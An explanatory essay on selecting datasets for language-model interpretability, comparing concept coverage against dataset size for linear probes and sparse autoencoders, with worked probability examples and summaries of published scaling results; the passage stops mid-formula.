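# Choosing a Dataset for Language-Model Interpretability: Concept Coverage versus Size

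## What a dataset does in an interpretability experiment

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a trained model. For language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of the work concerns representation, meaning which properties of a text the model encodes while processing it, and in what form. Such a property is usually called a "concept". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise", and allows for concepts that have no natural human description.

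Researchers mostly study these representations by running text through the model, recording the intermediate numbers it computes, and fitting a simpler tool to the recordings. Every finding therefore depends on the choice of text. If the text is all news reports and none of them mentions chess, researchers can't learn from the recordings how the model represents chess openings.

### From a sentence to an activation

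A language model first splits a sentence such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence has roughly one token per word and one for the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, so a sentence of eight tokens yields eight activations at every layer. An activation's length depends on the model. It is 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

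The models discussed here process text from left to right, so each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. If a sentence says that Chicago is in Canada, the activation for "Chicago" carries no information about the later word "Canada", and the activations cannot reflect whether the sentence is true until near its end.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested where it does show up. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim about Chicago and asked for a verdict, then a second prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the claim true. They copied activations one at a time from the second run into the first and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Apart from the city's name and the very end of the prompt, the positions that affected the answer were the last word of the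 claim and its full stop. For this model, they then studied the full stop's activation at layer 15.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, where the further an activation lies along the direction, the more of the property is present. Barez and colleagues also require that pushing an activation along the direction change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

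### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of an activation's numbers predicts a property that somebody has named in advance. The experimenter collects texts with labels (y = 1 for true statements, y = 0 for false ones), records one activation h for each, and fits the weights. With logistic regression the probe is

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

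and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimise the cross-entropy over the n examples:

−(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The difference-of-means probe involves no optimisation. It averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The score of a new activation h is θ · h, and σ again turns this score into a number between 0 and 1. When the activations are centred on zero, a positive score counts as "true".

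These two methods can give different directions from the same data. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, the difference of means uses only the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the individual examples. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where logistic regression goes wrong. If another feature varies in the dataset independently of truth, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression adjusts its weights to reduce interference from that feature. The result is then no longer the best estimate of the truth direction.

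The difference of means also depends on the dataset, since anything that differs on average between the classes ends up in θ. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. In the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation is −0.63. A probe fitted only to the plain statements could be tracking how probable the text is instead of whether it is true, and testing it on more plain statements would not reveal the mistake. Even a probe without this flaw shows only that the information is present, and an intervention is needed to determine whether the model uses it.

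A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. The difficulty it addresses is that models seem to represent more features than an activation has numbers, by overlapping them, so a single number in the vector rarely has one meaning. An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The entries are called latents, and their number is the dictionary width. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer model whose activations had 512 numbers, and tried widths from 512 to 131,072. The encoder and decoder are

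z = ReLU(E(h − c) + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, a and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z lists how strongly each latent fires on this activation, and each column of D is one latent's direction. Training minimises

L = average over the dataset of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the error of the reconstruction ĥ. The second is the sum of the entries of z, weighted by λ, which penalises every latent that fires. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that without this penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. The columns of D must also keep length one. Otherwise, training could shrink z and scale up D to match, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of latents that fire. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, with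 k often between 32 and 150.

The text affects training through the average over the dataset. Training favours latents that lower this average, so whatever is common in the text shapes the dictionary most, and a concept that never occurs in the text has no effect.

A latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not be a feature of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that, for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared between training runs that differed just in their random starting weights.

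### Fitting, naming and testing

Besides fitting an SAE, a dataset is used to name its latents, which come out of training with only index numbers. To name a latent, a researcher or a language model looks through the texts on which it fires most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 do this, then asked a language model to use the description to predict where the latent would fire on other text. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. One latent was described as "legal terms and court case references" and scored 0.19. Another, described as instances of the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. The examples in the dataset limit how accurate a name can be. If the only formal citations in a corpus come from court rulings, a latent for citations in general will look like a latent for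 law.

Researchers name a probe's direction in advance, after the labels in its training data, and that name may be wrong. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for rhetorical questions to two datasets, one from Twitter and one from Reddit. Each probe worked on the other dataset, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But when probes from the two sources ranked the same texts, the overlap among the top-ranked ones was often below 0.2. Yao and colleagues read those texts and found that some probes picked out a rhetorical stance running through a long argument while others picked out local question syntax, even though both kinds had the same label.

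The remaining job is testing, where practice varies a good deal. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) distinguishes the "fitting dataset" from the "evaluation dataset", and repeats each experiment 100 times with a new random subset of the fitting dataset, normally 1,600 sentences. SAE researchers often use one corpus for every job. Bricken and colleagues trained the language model on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They ran 40 million passages of the Pile through the model, sampled 250 tokens from each, and fitted the SAE to just over 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion activations. They drew the examples displayed for each latent from a subset of 100 million tokens of the same data. To name each latent automatically, they gave the model Claude 2 a set of 49 examples, including strong activations, weaker ones and some chosen at random.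 They tested the resulting name on 60 other examples.

They kept the 49 and the 60 apart, which guards against a description that fits only its examples. But a concept the Pile lacks would be missing from the fitting data, the examples used for naming and the test, so no score would fall. The same holds for *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026), which fitted SAEs to activations from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and scored them on a million other FineWeb tokens. When it switched to mathematical text and to Python code, it again tested each SAE on held-out text from its own domain. This is a sensible way to measure how much data an SAE needs to reconstruct a given source, but it cannot show what the source leaves out.

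### What "size" and "diversity" count

Papers on this subject use "size" for at least five quantities, which can differ greatly for the same dataset. The number of documents is the loosest measure. Cunningham and colleagues got about 7 million activations from 10,000 documents in the Pile, or some 700 per document. Tokens are the natural unit for an SAE, because each token gives one activation at the layer under study, but a token count can overstate how much data a probe has. The Twitter dataset that Yao and colleagues used has 4,997 labelled questions, averaging 38.9 tokens with their context, or about 194,000 tokens in all. Their main probes use only the last token's activation, so each question provides one activation, and only 3,200 of the questions are for fitting.

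The remaining distinction is between the number of unique activations, U, and the total number of presentations, N. An experimenter can store activations and train on them repeatedly, in which case each one appears N / U times. At the extreme of their grid, Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on 1.28 billion presentations of only 10 million unique activations, which is 128 passes. Bricken and colleagues never repeated an activation, so N and U were equal. A report that an SAE "trained on a billion tokens" could therefore mean a billion unique activations or repeated passes over fewer.

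"Diversity" is worse, because the word refers to different kinds of things. Koriagin and colleagues mean the number of unique activations, which is a measure of size. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, mean geometric spread. They compare random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This favours unusually long vectors, which don't necessarily come from a wider range of subjects.

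Other work measures a dataset by its content. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is about choosing data to train language models rather than to interpret them. It takes the task-relevant SAE latents that fire somewhere in a large reference corpus and computes the share that also fire in a given dataset. This comes closer to counting concepts, although it can count only those for which the SAE already has a latent. Marks and Tegmark instead vary the kind of example by combining small datasets, each with its own topic and sentence template.

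One of those small sets shows how far the measures can differ. It consists of 1,980 statements of the form "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." Pairing each of 45 number words with every other, in both orders, gives exactly that many. If the set was built that way, it has 1,980 labelled examples, half of them true, and gives 1,980 different activations at the full stop. It gives only 45 at the word "than", because by then the model has processed only the first number, and the same opening always produces the same vector. A hundred passes over the full stops would make 198,000 presentations without adding any new activations. Every statement is of the same kind, so the set's diversity, counted by kinds of statement, is 1.

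By comparison, the opening sentences of 200 encyclopedia articles on 200 subjects, at 25 tokens each, give only 5,000 activations, but they range over subjects as varied as coral reefs, treaties and enzymes. Concept coverage, however, means the number of distinct concepts that occur often enough for a tool to detect them. Each subject appears only once, which is too few times to fit anything to it, so the 200 sentences may do nearly as badly as the 1,980.

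### Three positions on choosing the text

One position is to cover more concepts, on the grounds that a tool can pick up only what occurs in its fitting data. Koriagin and colleagues write that showing it the same activations again "cannot introduce an absent feature". Another is to collect more data, on the grounds that a large enough sample will eventually include rare concepts and that latents improve with volume. Bricken and colleagues reported that more data made their latents "sharper" and easier to interpret. The last is to match the data to the intended use. Someone studying how a chat model refuses requests would fit the SAE to chats, as *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* does with the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat.

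## The case for covering more concepts

Collecting more of the same text will fix a shortage of examples of a common concept, but it won't help with a concept the text never mentions. This is the first reason to put coverage before size.

### How many concepts a sample contains

Suppose that each draw from a source of text shows a given concept with probability p, and that the draws are independent. One draw misses the concept with probability 1 − p, so U draws all miss it with probability

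(1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU)

Koriagin and colleagues base their point about repeated activations on this formula, because repeating activations does not change U. If a concept occurs on average once in a million draws, a sample of a million draws has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of about three million has a 5% chance.

The approximation depends only on the product pU, so switching to a source where the concept is 100 times as common does as much for that concept as collecting 100 times as much text. It also requires running far fewer tokens through the model.

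To get from one concept to many, give concept i the value 1 if it appears at least once in the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The average of this value is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^U, and adding up over all concepts gives the expected number seen:

E[concepts seen] = Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^U ]

This holds even if some concepts tend to occur together, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not its terms are independent.

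With 10,000 equally frequent concepts and 10,000 draws of one concept each, every concept has probability p = 1/10,000 on each draw and goes unseen with probability 0.9999^10,000 = 0.368. The expected number of concepts seen is 10,000 × 0.632, or about 6,320.

Real text is much less even. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the item at rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r. To turn these into probabilities, divide by their total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 = 9.788. The most common concept then has p = 1/9.788 = 0.102, so 10,000 draws should show it about 1,022 times, and they should show the concept at rank r about 1,022/r times. The chance of seeing that concept at all is close to 1 − e^(−1,022/r), which is nearly 1 at rank 100, 64% at rank 1,000 and 10% at rank 10,000. Adding these chances up by band gives:

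- ranks 1 to 100: all 100 concepts
- ranks 101 to 1,000: about 756 of 900
- ranks 1,001 to 10,000: about 1,957 of 9,000

The total is about 2,813 concepts, less than half the 6,320 for equal frequencies. The 100 most common concepts take up 53% of the draws, and repeat draws of the same concept add nothing to coverage. Raising U in the same sum shows that the uneven source needs about 42,300 draws to reach 6,320 concepts, or 4.2 times as much data. The chance that the next draw from the uneven source shows a new concept also falls, from 18% after 10,000 draws to below 7% after 42,300.

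### Two objections to the formula

One sighting is not enough to learn a concept. A single activation is a mixture of everything the model represents at that token, so it cannot fix the direction of any one feature. A better count includes only concepts that occur at least m times, each of which has the probability

P(at least m) = 1 − Σ C(U, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(U−j), summing over j from 0 to m − 1

where C(U, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of U. For the same 10,000 concepts, the expected counts are:

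| Draws | Seen at least once: equal frequencies | Seen at least once: 1/rank | Seen at least 10 times: equal frequencies | Seen at least 10 times: 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 2,813 | 0 | 113 |
| 50,000 | 9,933 | 6,793 | 318 | 567 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 9,645 | 9,950 | 2,270 |

With a threshold of ten, the even source does worse at first. After 10,000 draws, almost none of its concepts have appeared ten times, while the uneven source has covered its hundred or so most common concepts. The even source overtakes it between 50,000 and 60,000 draws and is far ahead by 200,000. So covering more concepts is better only when the budget allows about m examples of each. With a smaller budget, it is better to choose fewer concepts and sample each one adequately.

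There is no agreed value for m, but a synthetic experiment in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a rough idea. It used 100,000 samples, each the sum of three features picked at random from 4,096, so each feature appeared about 73 times on average. The paper's own training algorithm recovered nearly all the features. Real activations are messier, so they probably require more than 73 appearances per feature. By contrast, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on a vision model's representations of bird photographs learned no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the photographs showed.

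A dataset also has to show each concept in different combinations with other concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk. That person could describe every view with a single word for the pair, and would need two words only after seeing a tree without a sidewalk. If two features always fire together in a dataset, no method can tell them apart using that dataset, however large m is.

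The other objection is that tokens are not independent draws. An article about a rare disease may name it twenty times, and most other articles never will. If a concept makes up one token in a million, a corpus of ten million tokens (10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each) has ten expected mentions, and the formula puts the chance of absence at e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. But if the mentions come twenty to a document, the expected number of documents with the concept is only 0.5, and the chance that the corpus has none is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

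Koriagin and colleagues accept this point. They use the formula to motivate their experiments and do not claim that it guarantees how much data is enough. The formula works better if U is the number of documents instead of the number of tokens. This change supports covering more concepts, because a few tokens from each of many documents will usually include more concepts than the same number of tokens from a few long documents.

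### A dictionary runs out of latents

Even if a concept occurs thousands of times, an SAE may not give it a latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as the problem of dividing N latents among the features in the data. In their simplest case each feature is either present or absent. A present feature with no latent costs 1 in reconstruction error, and one with a latent costs only the sparsity penalty λ. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ, then giving it a latent lowers the average loss by

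pᵢ(1 − λ)

A dictionary with N latents has the lowest loss when it represents the N most frequent features. More text from the same source doesn't change any feature's frequency pᵢ, so the dictionary still omits every feature ranked below the Nth. To include a rarer concept, the experimenter has to widen the dictionary or change the mix of text. This is a stronger argument for coverage than the absence formula because it applies even with unlimited data.

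Michaud and colleagues also study one of the complications that the simple case leaves out. Some features vary continuously, like position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more latents. In one simulation where the most frequent feature behaved like this, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. When they let the distance from the circle's centre vary too, extra latents soon stopped lowering the SAE's loss. They leave open whether real models have this problem.

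A feature's strength matters as well as its frequency, because the loss measures squared error. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) builds synthetic data in which some features fire on 2% of samples with typical size 1, and others on 20% with typical size 0.2. Each rare, strong feature contributes 0.02 × 1² = 0.02 to the average squared activation, and each common, weak one contributes 0.20 × 0.2² = 0.008, so in this data a latent for a rare feature reduces the loss more.

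Real SAEs don't divide their latents so neatly either. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features with a skewed frequency distribution and fitted SAEs with 4,096 latents. Even the rarest feature had plenty of training examples, firing on about 1 sample in 2,000, or roughly 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. Yet the best SAE design reached an average F1 of only about 0.88 (a score that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect), even though they scored each latent against the feature it matched best. They attribute part of the problem to latents that mix several features, which training encourages when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features.

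A sparse autoencoder can miss features even when it has enough latents for all of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs with 3,200 latents on 3,200 known features. When the features were equally frequent, the TopK design recovered them almost perfectly, while the other three recovered almost none. When the frequencies varied, all four designs captured only the most frequent features. The TopK result is direct, though artificial, evidence for evening out feature frequencies, because only the frequencies changed.

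### Concept frequency in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

The best-known evidence from a large model is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which fitted three SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. That left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive.

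The researchers tested which concepts had a latent of their own. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned only mid-twentieth-century physicists would fail, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would be just enough for it to pass.

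Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest was incomplete. It had latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Sonnet could list all of them when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. A chemical element almost always had a latent if it appeared often in the training text, but had none if it appeared rarely or not at all.

To put numbers on this, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity, and estimated each one's frequency by searching for the word in a stand-in for the SAE's training data. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed was similar in all four categories. For each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent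 was slightly below

1 / (number of alive latents)

For the largest dictionary, that is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. Rescaling frequency by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincide. Counting only the alive latents makes a large difference. The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but it reaches concepts only about 12 times as rare.

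Templeton and colleagues concluded that a dictionary should need on the order of a billion alive latents before it has one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They also concluded that if an SAE needs some fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the amount of training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. This second conclusion is the at-least-m argument again, and they derived it from an assumption without testing it.

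The method would miss a latent that ranked sixth on the prompt or had a poor explanation. The SAE may also reconstruct a concept that has no latent of its own by combining others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The main limitation, which they point out themselves, is that they trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so a concept that was rare for the SAE had also been rare for the model. The SAE may have had too few examples of some boroughs, which would be a reason to change the dataset, or Sonnet may represent those boroughs less distinctly, which would not.

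### What later work found

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, kept the language model fixed and changed only the text used to train the SAE. They started with an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Gemma-2b's activations on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They then searched OpenWebText for passages similar to a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers, and continued training the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they continued training another copy on the full collection.

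They then took the ten output tokens that each latent promoted most and checked which words from physics papers were among them. The SAE trained on the retrieved passages covered a much larger share of the rare words, many of them physics terms. Both SAEs used the same model and dictionary width, so the difference came from the SAEs' training data. Promoting a word is only a rough sign that a latent represents the concept, but the comparison separates the two explanations that the 2024 analysis could not.

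The model's training data matters too. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a single linear map from the model's activation for the subject to its activation for the answer, and tested whether edits based on the map changed the model's answers as intended. They also counted how often each subject and answer occurred together in the model's training text. The success of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with these counts. The maps worked consistently once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training the model reached that number. Some relations formed good maps with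 fewer occurrences, so these thresholds are sufficient but not necessary.

In October 2026 Peng and colleagues turned the link between frequency and width into a theorem. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, of which only a few are active at a time. Under that assumption, and with the right sparsity, a well-trained dictionary of m latents recovers every feature whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

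pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here T(m) is the combined frequency of all features except the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary widens, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features.

The guarantee is weak for very uneven text. In the 1/rank example above, with 1,000 latents, the concepts beyond the first 1,000 account for 24% of draws, while the most common concept accounts for only 10%. Unless C is well below 1, the theorem guarantees nothing in this example. Peng and colleagues recovered far more features in simulations than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is probably loose.

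Peng and colleagues used two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in every wider one, and the more frequent features were more likely to persist. Wider dictionaries kept a similar number of broad features and added a longer tail of specific ones. Templeton and colleagues' 2024 results could suggest instead that wider dictionaries replace broad concepts with narrow ones, because a single "San Francisco" latent in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

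### What flattening the frequencies loses

One way to cover rare concepts better is to flatten the data, choosing text so that they occur about as often as common ones. In the worked example, that would cut the top concept from 10.2% of draws to 0.01%. However, the dataset would no longer show how often each concept occurs in the model's usual input. A latent that fires on 1% of flattened text might fire on 0.001% of what users type, and average reconstruction error can be low on flattened text but high on ordinary text. Flattening also leaves fewer latents to capture finer distinctions within common concepts.

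Ghosh and colleagues ran the closest experiment, comparing random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which spreads out activations rather than concepts. In the smallest sample from Gemma-2-2B, farthest-point sampling picked activations averaging 29% longer than those in the full stream, while random sampling left the average length unchanged. SAEs trained on random samples better preserved the model's next-word predictions, but those trained on farthest-point samples had higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons. If flattening by concept has the same effect, the latents would be easier to describe but would represent the model's ordinary activity less faithfully.

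Flattening also cannot add concepts that the model never learned. An experimenter can show an SAE ten thousand passages about an obscure river, but if the model rarely read about that river, the model may have no clean direction for it. The thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found apply to relations between pairs of words, not directly to single concepts, but they suggest that such gaps are common among rare facts. The same researchers found that the quality of a linear map helps predict how often its terms occurred in training, so training frequency is one of the things researchers can learn about a model. Each concept's original frequency is therefore worth recording before flattening. If the SAE still has no latent for the river after ten thousand passages, that record helps researchers tell whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE failed to find it.

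## The case for more data, and where it stops helping

A random sample of text preserves concept frequencies, so a researcher does not need to record them separately. The researcher also does not have to list concepts in advance, so nobody's idea of which ones matter can distort the result.

A dictionary with more latents should also need more activations, because every latent needs examples. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues expected the training data to grow in proportion to the number of features. More data also helps when a researcher publishes a finding about one latent and wants other people to find the same latent in their own SAEs, which they often can't do with little data. Rare concepts still matter on this view, but the remedy is to keep sampling until they turn up.

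### From five million activations to forty billion

The amount of training data grew quickly. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million activations, making one to three passes over them. Each run took under an hour on a single GPU. Wider dictionaries already took longer to converge. That same year, Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, without repeats, for a model with only one layer.

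At that scale, storage becomes a problem. One activation from Llama 3.1 8B takes 8 KiB, so 8 billion of them would fill about 60 TiB. Many researchers therefore stream their data. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* describes one version, in which a buffer holds activations from a few thousand passages. The training code draws from the buffer at random until it is half empty, then refills it from new text. Streaming needs very little disk space, but training a second SAE with different settings requires running the language model over the text again.

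In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, 800 times the most that Cunningham and colleagues used. Training still ended before convergence because the compute ran out.

To find out how data needs grow with width, Gao and colleagues also trained smaller dictionaries until the loss had nearly stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore raised the token count by a little over half, so there were about a fifth to a quarter fewer tokens per latent. They point out that the trend must stop holding at some width, since otherwise a wide enough dictionary would have almost no examples per latent.

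Some of these runs reused tokens, with the older SAE designs that served as baselines trained on six to eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. The amount of data used in past runs reflects the resources researchers had, so it is weak evidence of how much data SAE training requires. According to Ghosh and colleagues, nobody before 2026 had systematically tested whether training required this much.

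### Where explained variance levels off

Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of unique activations independently of the amount of training. Their 96 runs cover every combination of four dictionary widths, three training budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activation presentations, counting repeats) and eight buffer sizes. The largest buffer holds a fresh activation for every presentation, while the smallest holds 1/128 as many and uses each one 128 times. The activations come from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, run on FineWeb web text. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK SAEs that fixes the average number of active latents per token (here 32) but lets the number vary between tokens.

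Very small buffers did badly, even when their activations were replayed many times. With 128 million presentations, increasing the number of unique activations from 1 million to 128 million raised explained variance from 0.580 to 0.639 for the dictionary of 16,000 latents. With only 1 million unique activations, widening the dictionary barely improved the score, which stayed between 0.580 and 0.587 for dictionaries of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 latents.

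Above a certain buffer size the curves flatten. Koriagin and colleagues put the start of the plateau at the smallest tested buffer that comes within 0.005 of the best explained variance for that width and budget, and they report it as an interval running up to the next tested size. For 1.28 billion presentations the results are:

| Dictionary width | Best explained variance | Start of plateau (unique activations) | Passes over the smaller buffer |
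|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.653 | 20–40M | 64 |
| 32k | 0.681 | 40–80M | 32 |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80–160M | 16 |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160–320M | 8 |

Storage also shrinks by a factor equal to the number of passes, which ranges from 8 to 64 across the grid. For the narrowest dictionary, 9.54 TiB of activations becomes 153 GiB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Computing time falls by less, because the SAE still trains on every token in every pass. For example, if running the language model on a token takes nine times as much compute as one SAE update, a 16-fold reduction in storage cuts total compute by a factor of 6.4. Koriagin and colleagues give the formula for this reduction but did not time any runs.

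The plateau doubles each time the width doubles, which is the best support so far for Templeton and colleagues' assumption that data should grow in proportion to features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth, but the two results are closer than they look. Koriagin and colleagues tested only buffer sizes that differed by factors of two, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between the qualifying size and the one below it. The eightfold increase in width might therefore have raised the threshold by anything from 4 to 16 times, whereas Gao and colleagues' exponents imply 3.5 to 3.9 times. Gao and colleagues also measured a different quantity, the number of tokens until convergence rather than the smallest set worth replaying.

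The flattening seems general. It appeared at layers 5 and 25 of the same model and in three sizes of another model, Qwen3. With 32,000 latents and 640 million presentations, TopK and JumpReLU (in which each latent learns its own firing threshold) plateaued at 40 million unique activations, as BatchTopK did.

The number of unique activations needed depends on the text. Koriagin and colleagues repeated the 32,000-latent experiment on two other sources, again with 640 million presentations. Python code needed 40 million unique activations, like web text, but mathematical text needed 80 million. At 40 million, the mathematics SAE was 0.0065 below its best score, narrowly missing the tolerance. The number needed also depends on the tolerance chosen. With a tolerance of 0.0025, Python needs 80 million too, and the 128,000-latent dictionary on web text needs 160 million out of 640 million, which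 is only a fourfold reduction. Each point in the grid is also a single run with no error bars.

### What the plateau leaves open

In their abstract for a 2026 conference, Koriagin and colleagues write that quality depends mainly on the number of unique activations, which they call "diversity". This doesn't support covering more subjects, because every buffer in the main grid samples the same web text. The experiments don't compare 40 million activations from the web with 40 million from a mix of web text, mathematics and code, so they can't show whether a second source would help.

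Explained variance is also a poor way to detect rare concepts. Suppose the 32 active latents contribute equally to each activation. A concept that occurs on one token in a million then accounts for about 1/32 of a millionth of the total variance, or 3 × 10⁻⁸. An SAE could lose 160,000 such concepts before its explained variance fell by 0.005, and the widest dictionary in the grid has fewer latents than that.

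This is probably less of a problem for small buffers than it sounds. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a dictionary of 128,000 latents would reach concepts that occur about once in 128,000 tokens, so it would not have a latent for a one-in-a-million concept however large the buffer. A buffer of 160 million activations has roughly 1,200 examples of a concept that occurs once in 128,000 tokens. That number is the same at all four widths, because the buffer size at which the plateau starts grows in proportion to width. If the rule carries over from Claude 3 Sonnet to Llama, a buffer of that size has plenty of examples of nearly every concept the dictionary has room for. Finding rarer concepts requires a wider dictionary and a larger buffer to match.

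The other scores followed explained variance only loosely. At 640 million presentations, automated interpretability scores levelled off at 40 million unique activations for the 16,000-latent dictionary and at 160 million for the two wider ones. These are two to four times the buffer that explained variance would suggest, but the differences beyond the recommended buffer were small. Feature absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to fire on some of its examples because a more specific latent fires instead, became more common in the two wider dictionaries as the buffer grew.

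### How much a repeated activation is worth

To predict the plateau without running a new grid, Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had devised in 2023 for language models trained on repeated text. With U unique activations and N presentations, each activation has

R = N/U − 1

repeats after its first showing. The formula assumes that repeats lose value exponentially, so that the r-th repeat is worth e^(−r/R*) of a fresh activation, where R* is a constant to fit. Adding up the repeats by integrating from 0 to R gives R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)), and the effective number of activations is

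N_eff = U [ 1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*)) ]

When R is much smaller than R*, repeats are nearly as good as new data and N_eff is close to N. When R is much larger than R*, N_eff approaches a ceiling of U(1 + R*), so further passes add almost nothing.

A single value of R* for the whole grid comes out at 13.7. For 640 million presentations this gives:

| Unique activations | Passes | Effective count |
|---|---|---|
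| 640M | 1 | 640M |
| 160M | 4 | 591M |
| 40M | 16 | 405M |
| 20M | 32 | 265M |
| 5M | 128 | 73M |

With 5 million unique activations the effective count has reached its ceiling, and ten times as much training would leave it at 73 million.

The formula fits better if R* varies with width. R* is then about 24 for 16,000 latents and about 8 for 128,000, so wide dictionaries benefit less from repeated data. The same 40 million activations, shown 16 times each, count as 486 million distinct activations for the narrow dictionary and 312 million for the wide one.

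An effective count of 405 million may sound like a big drop from 640 million, and the reason it costs so little is the second half of the law, which turns the count into explained variance. With the width D in thousands of latents and N_eff in millions, the fitted version is

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

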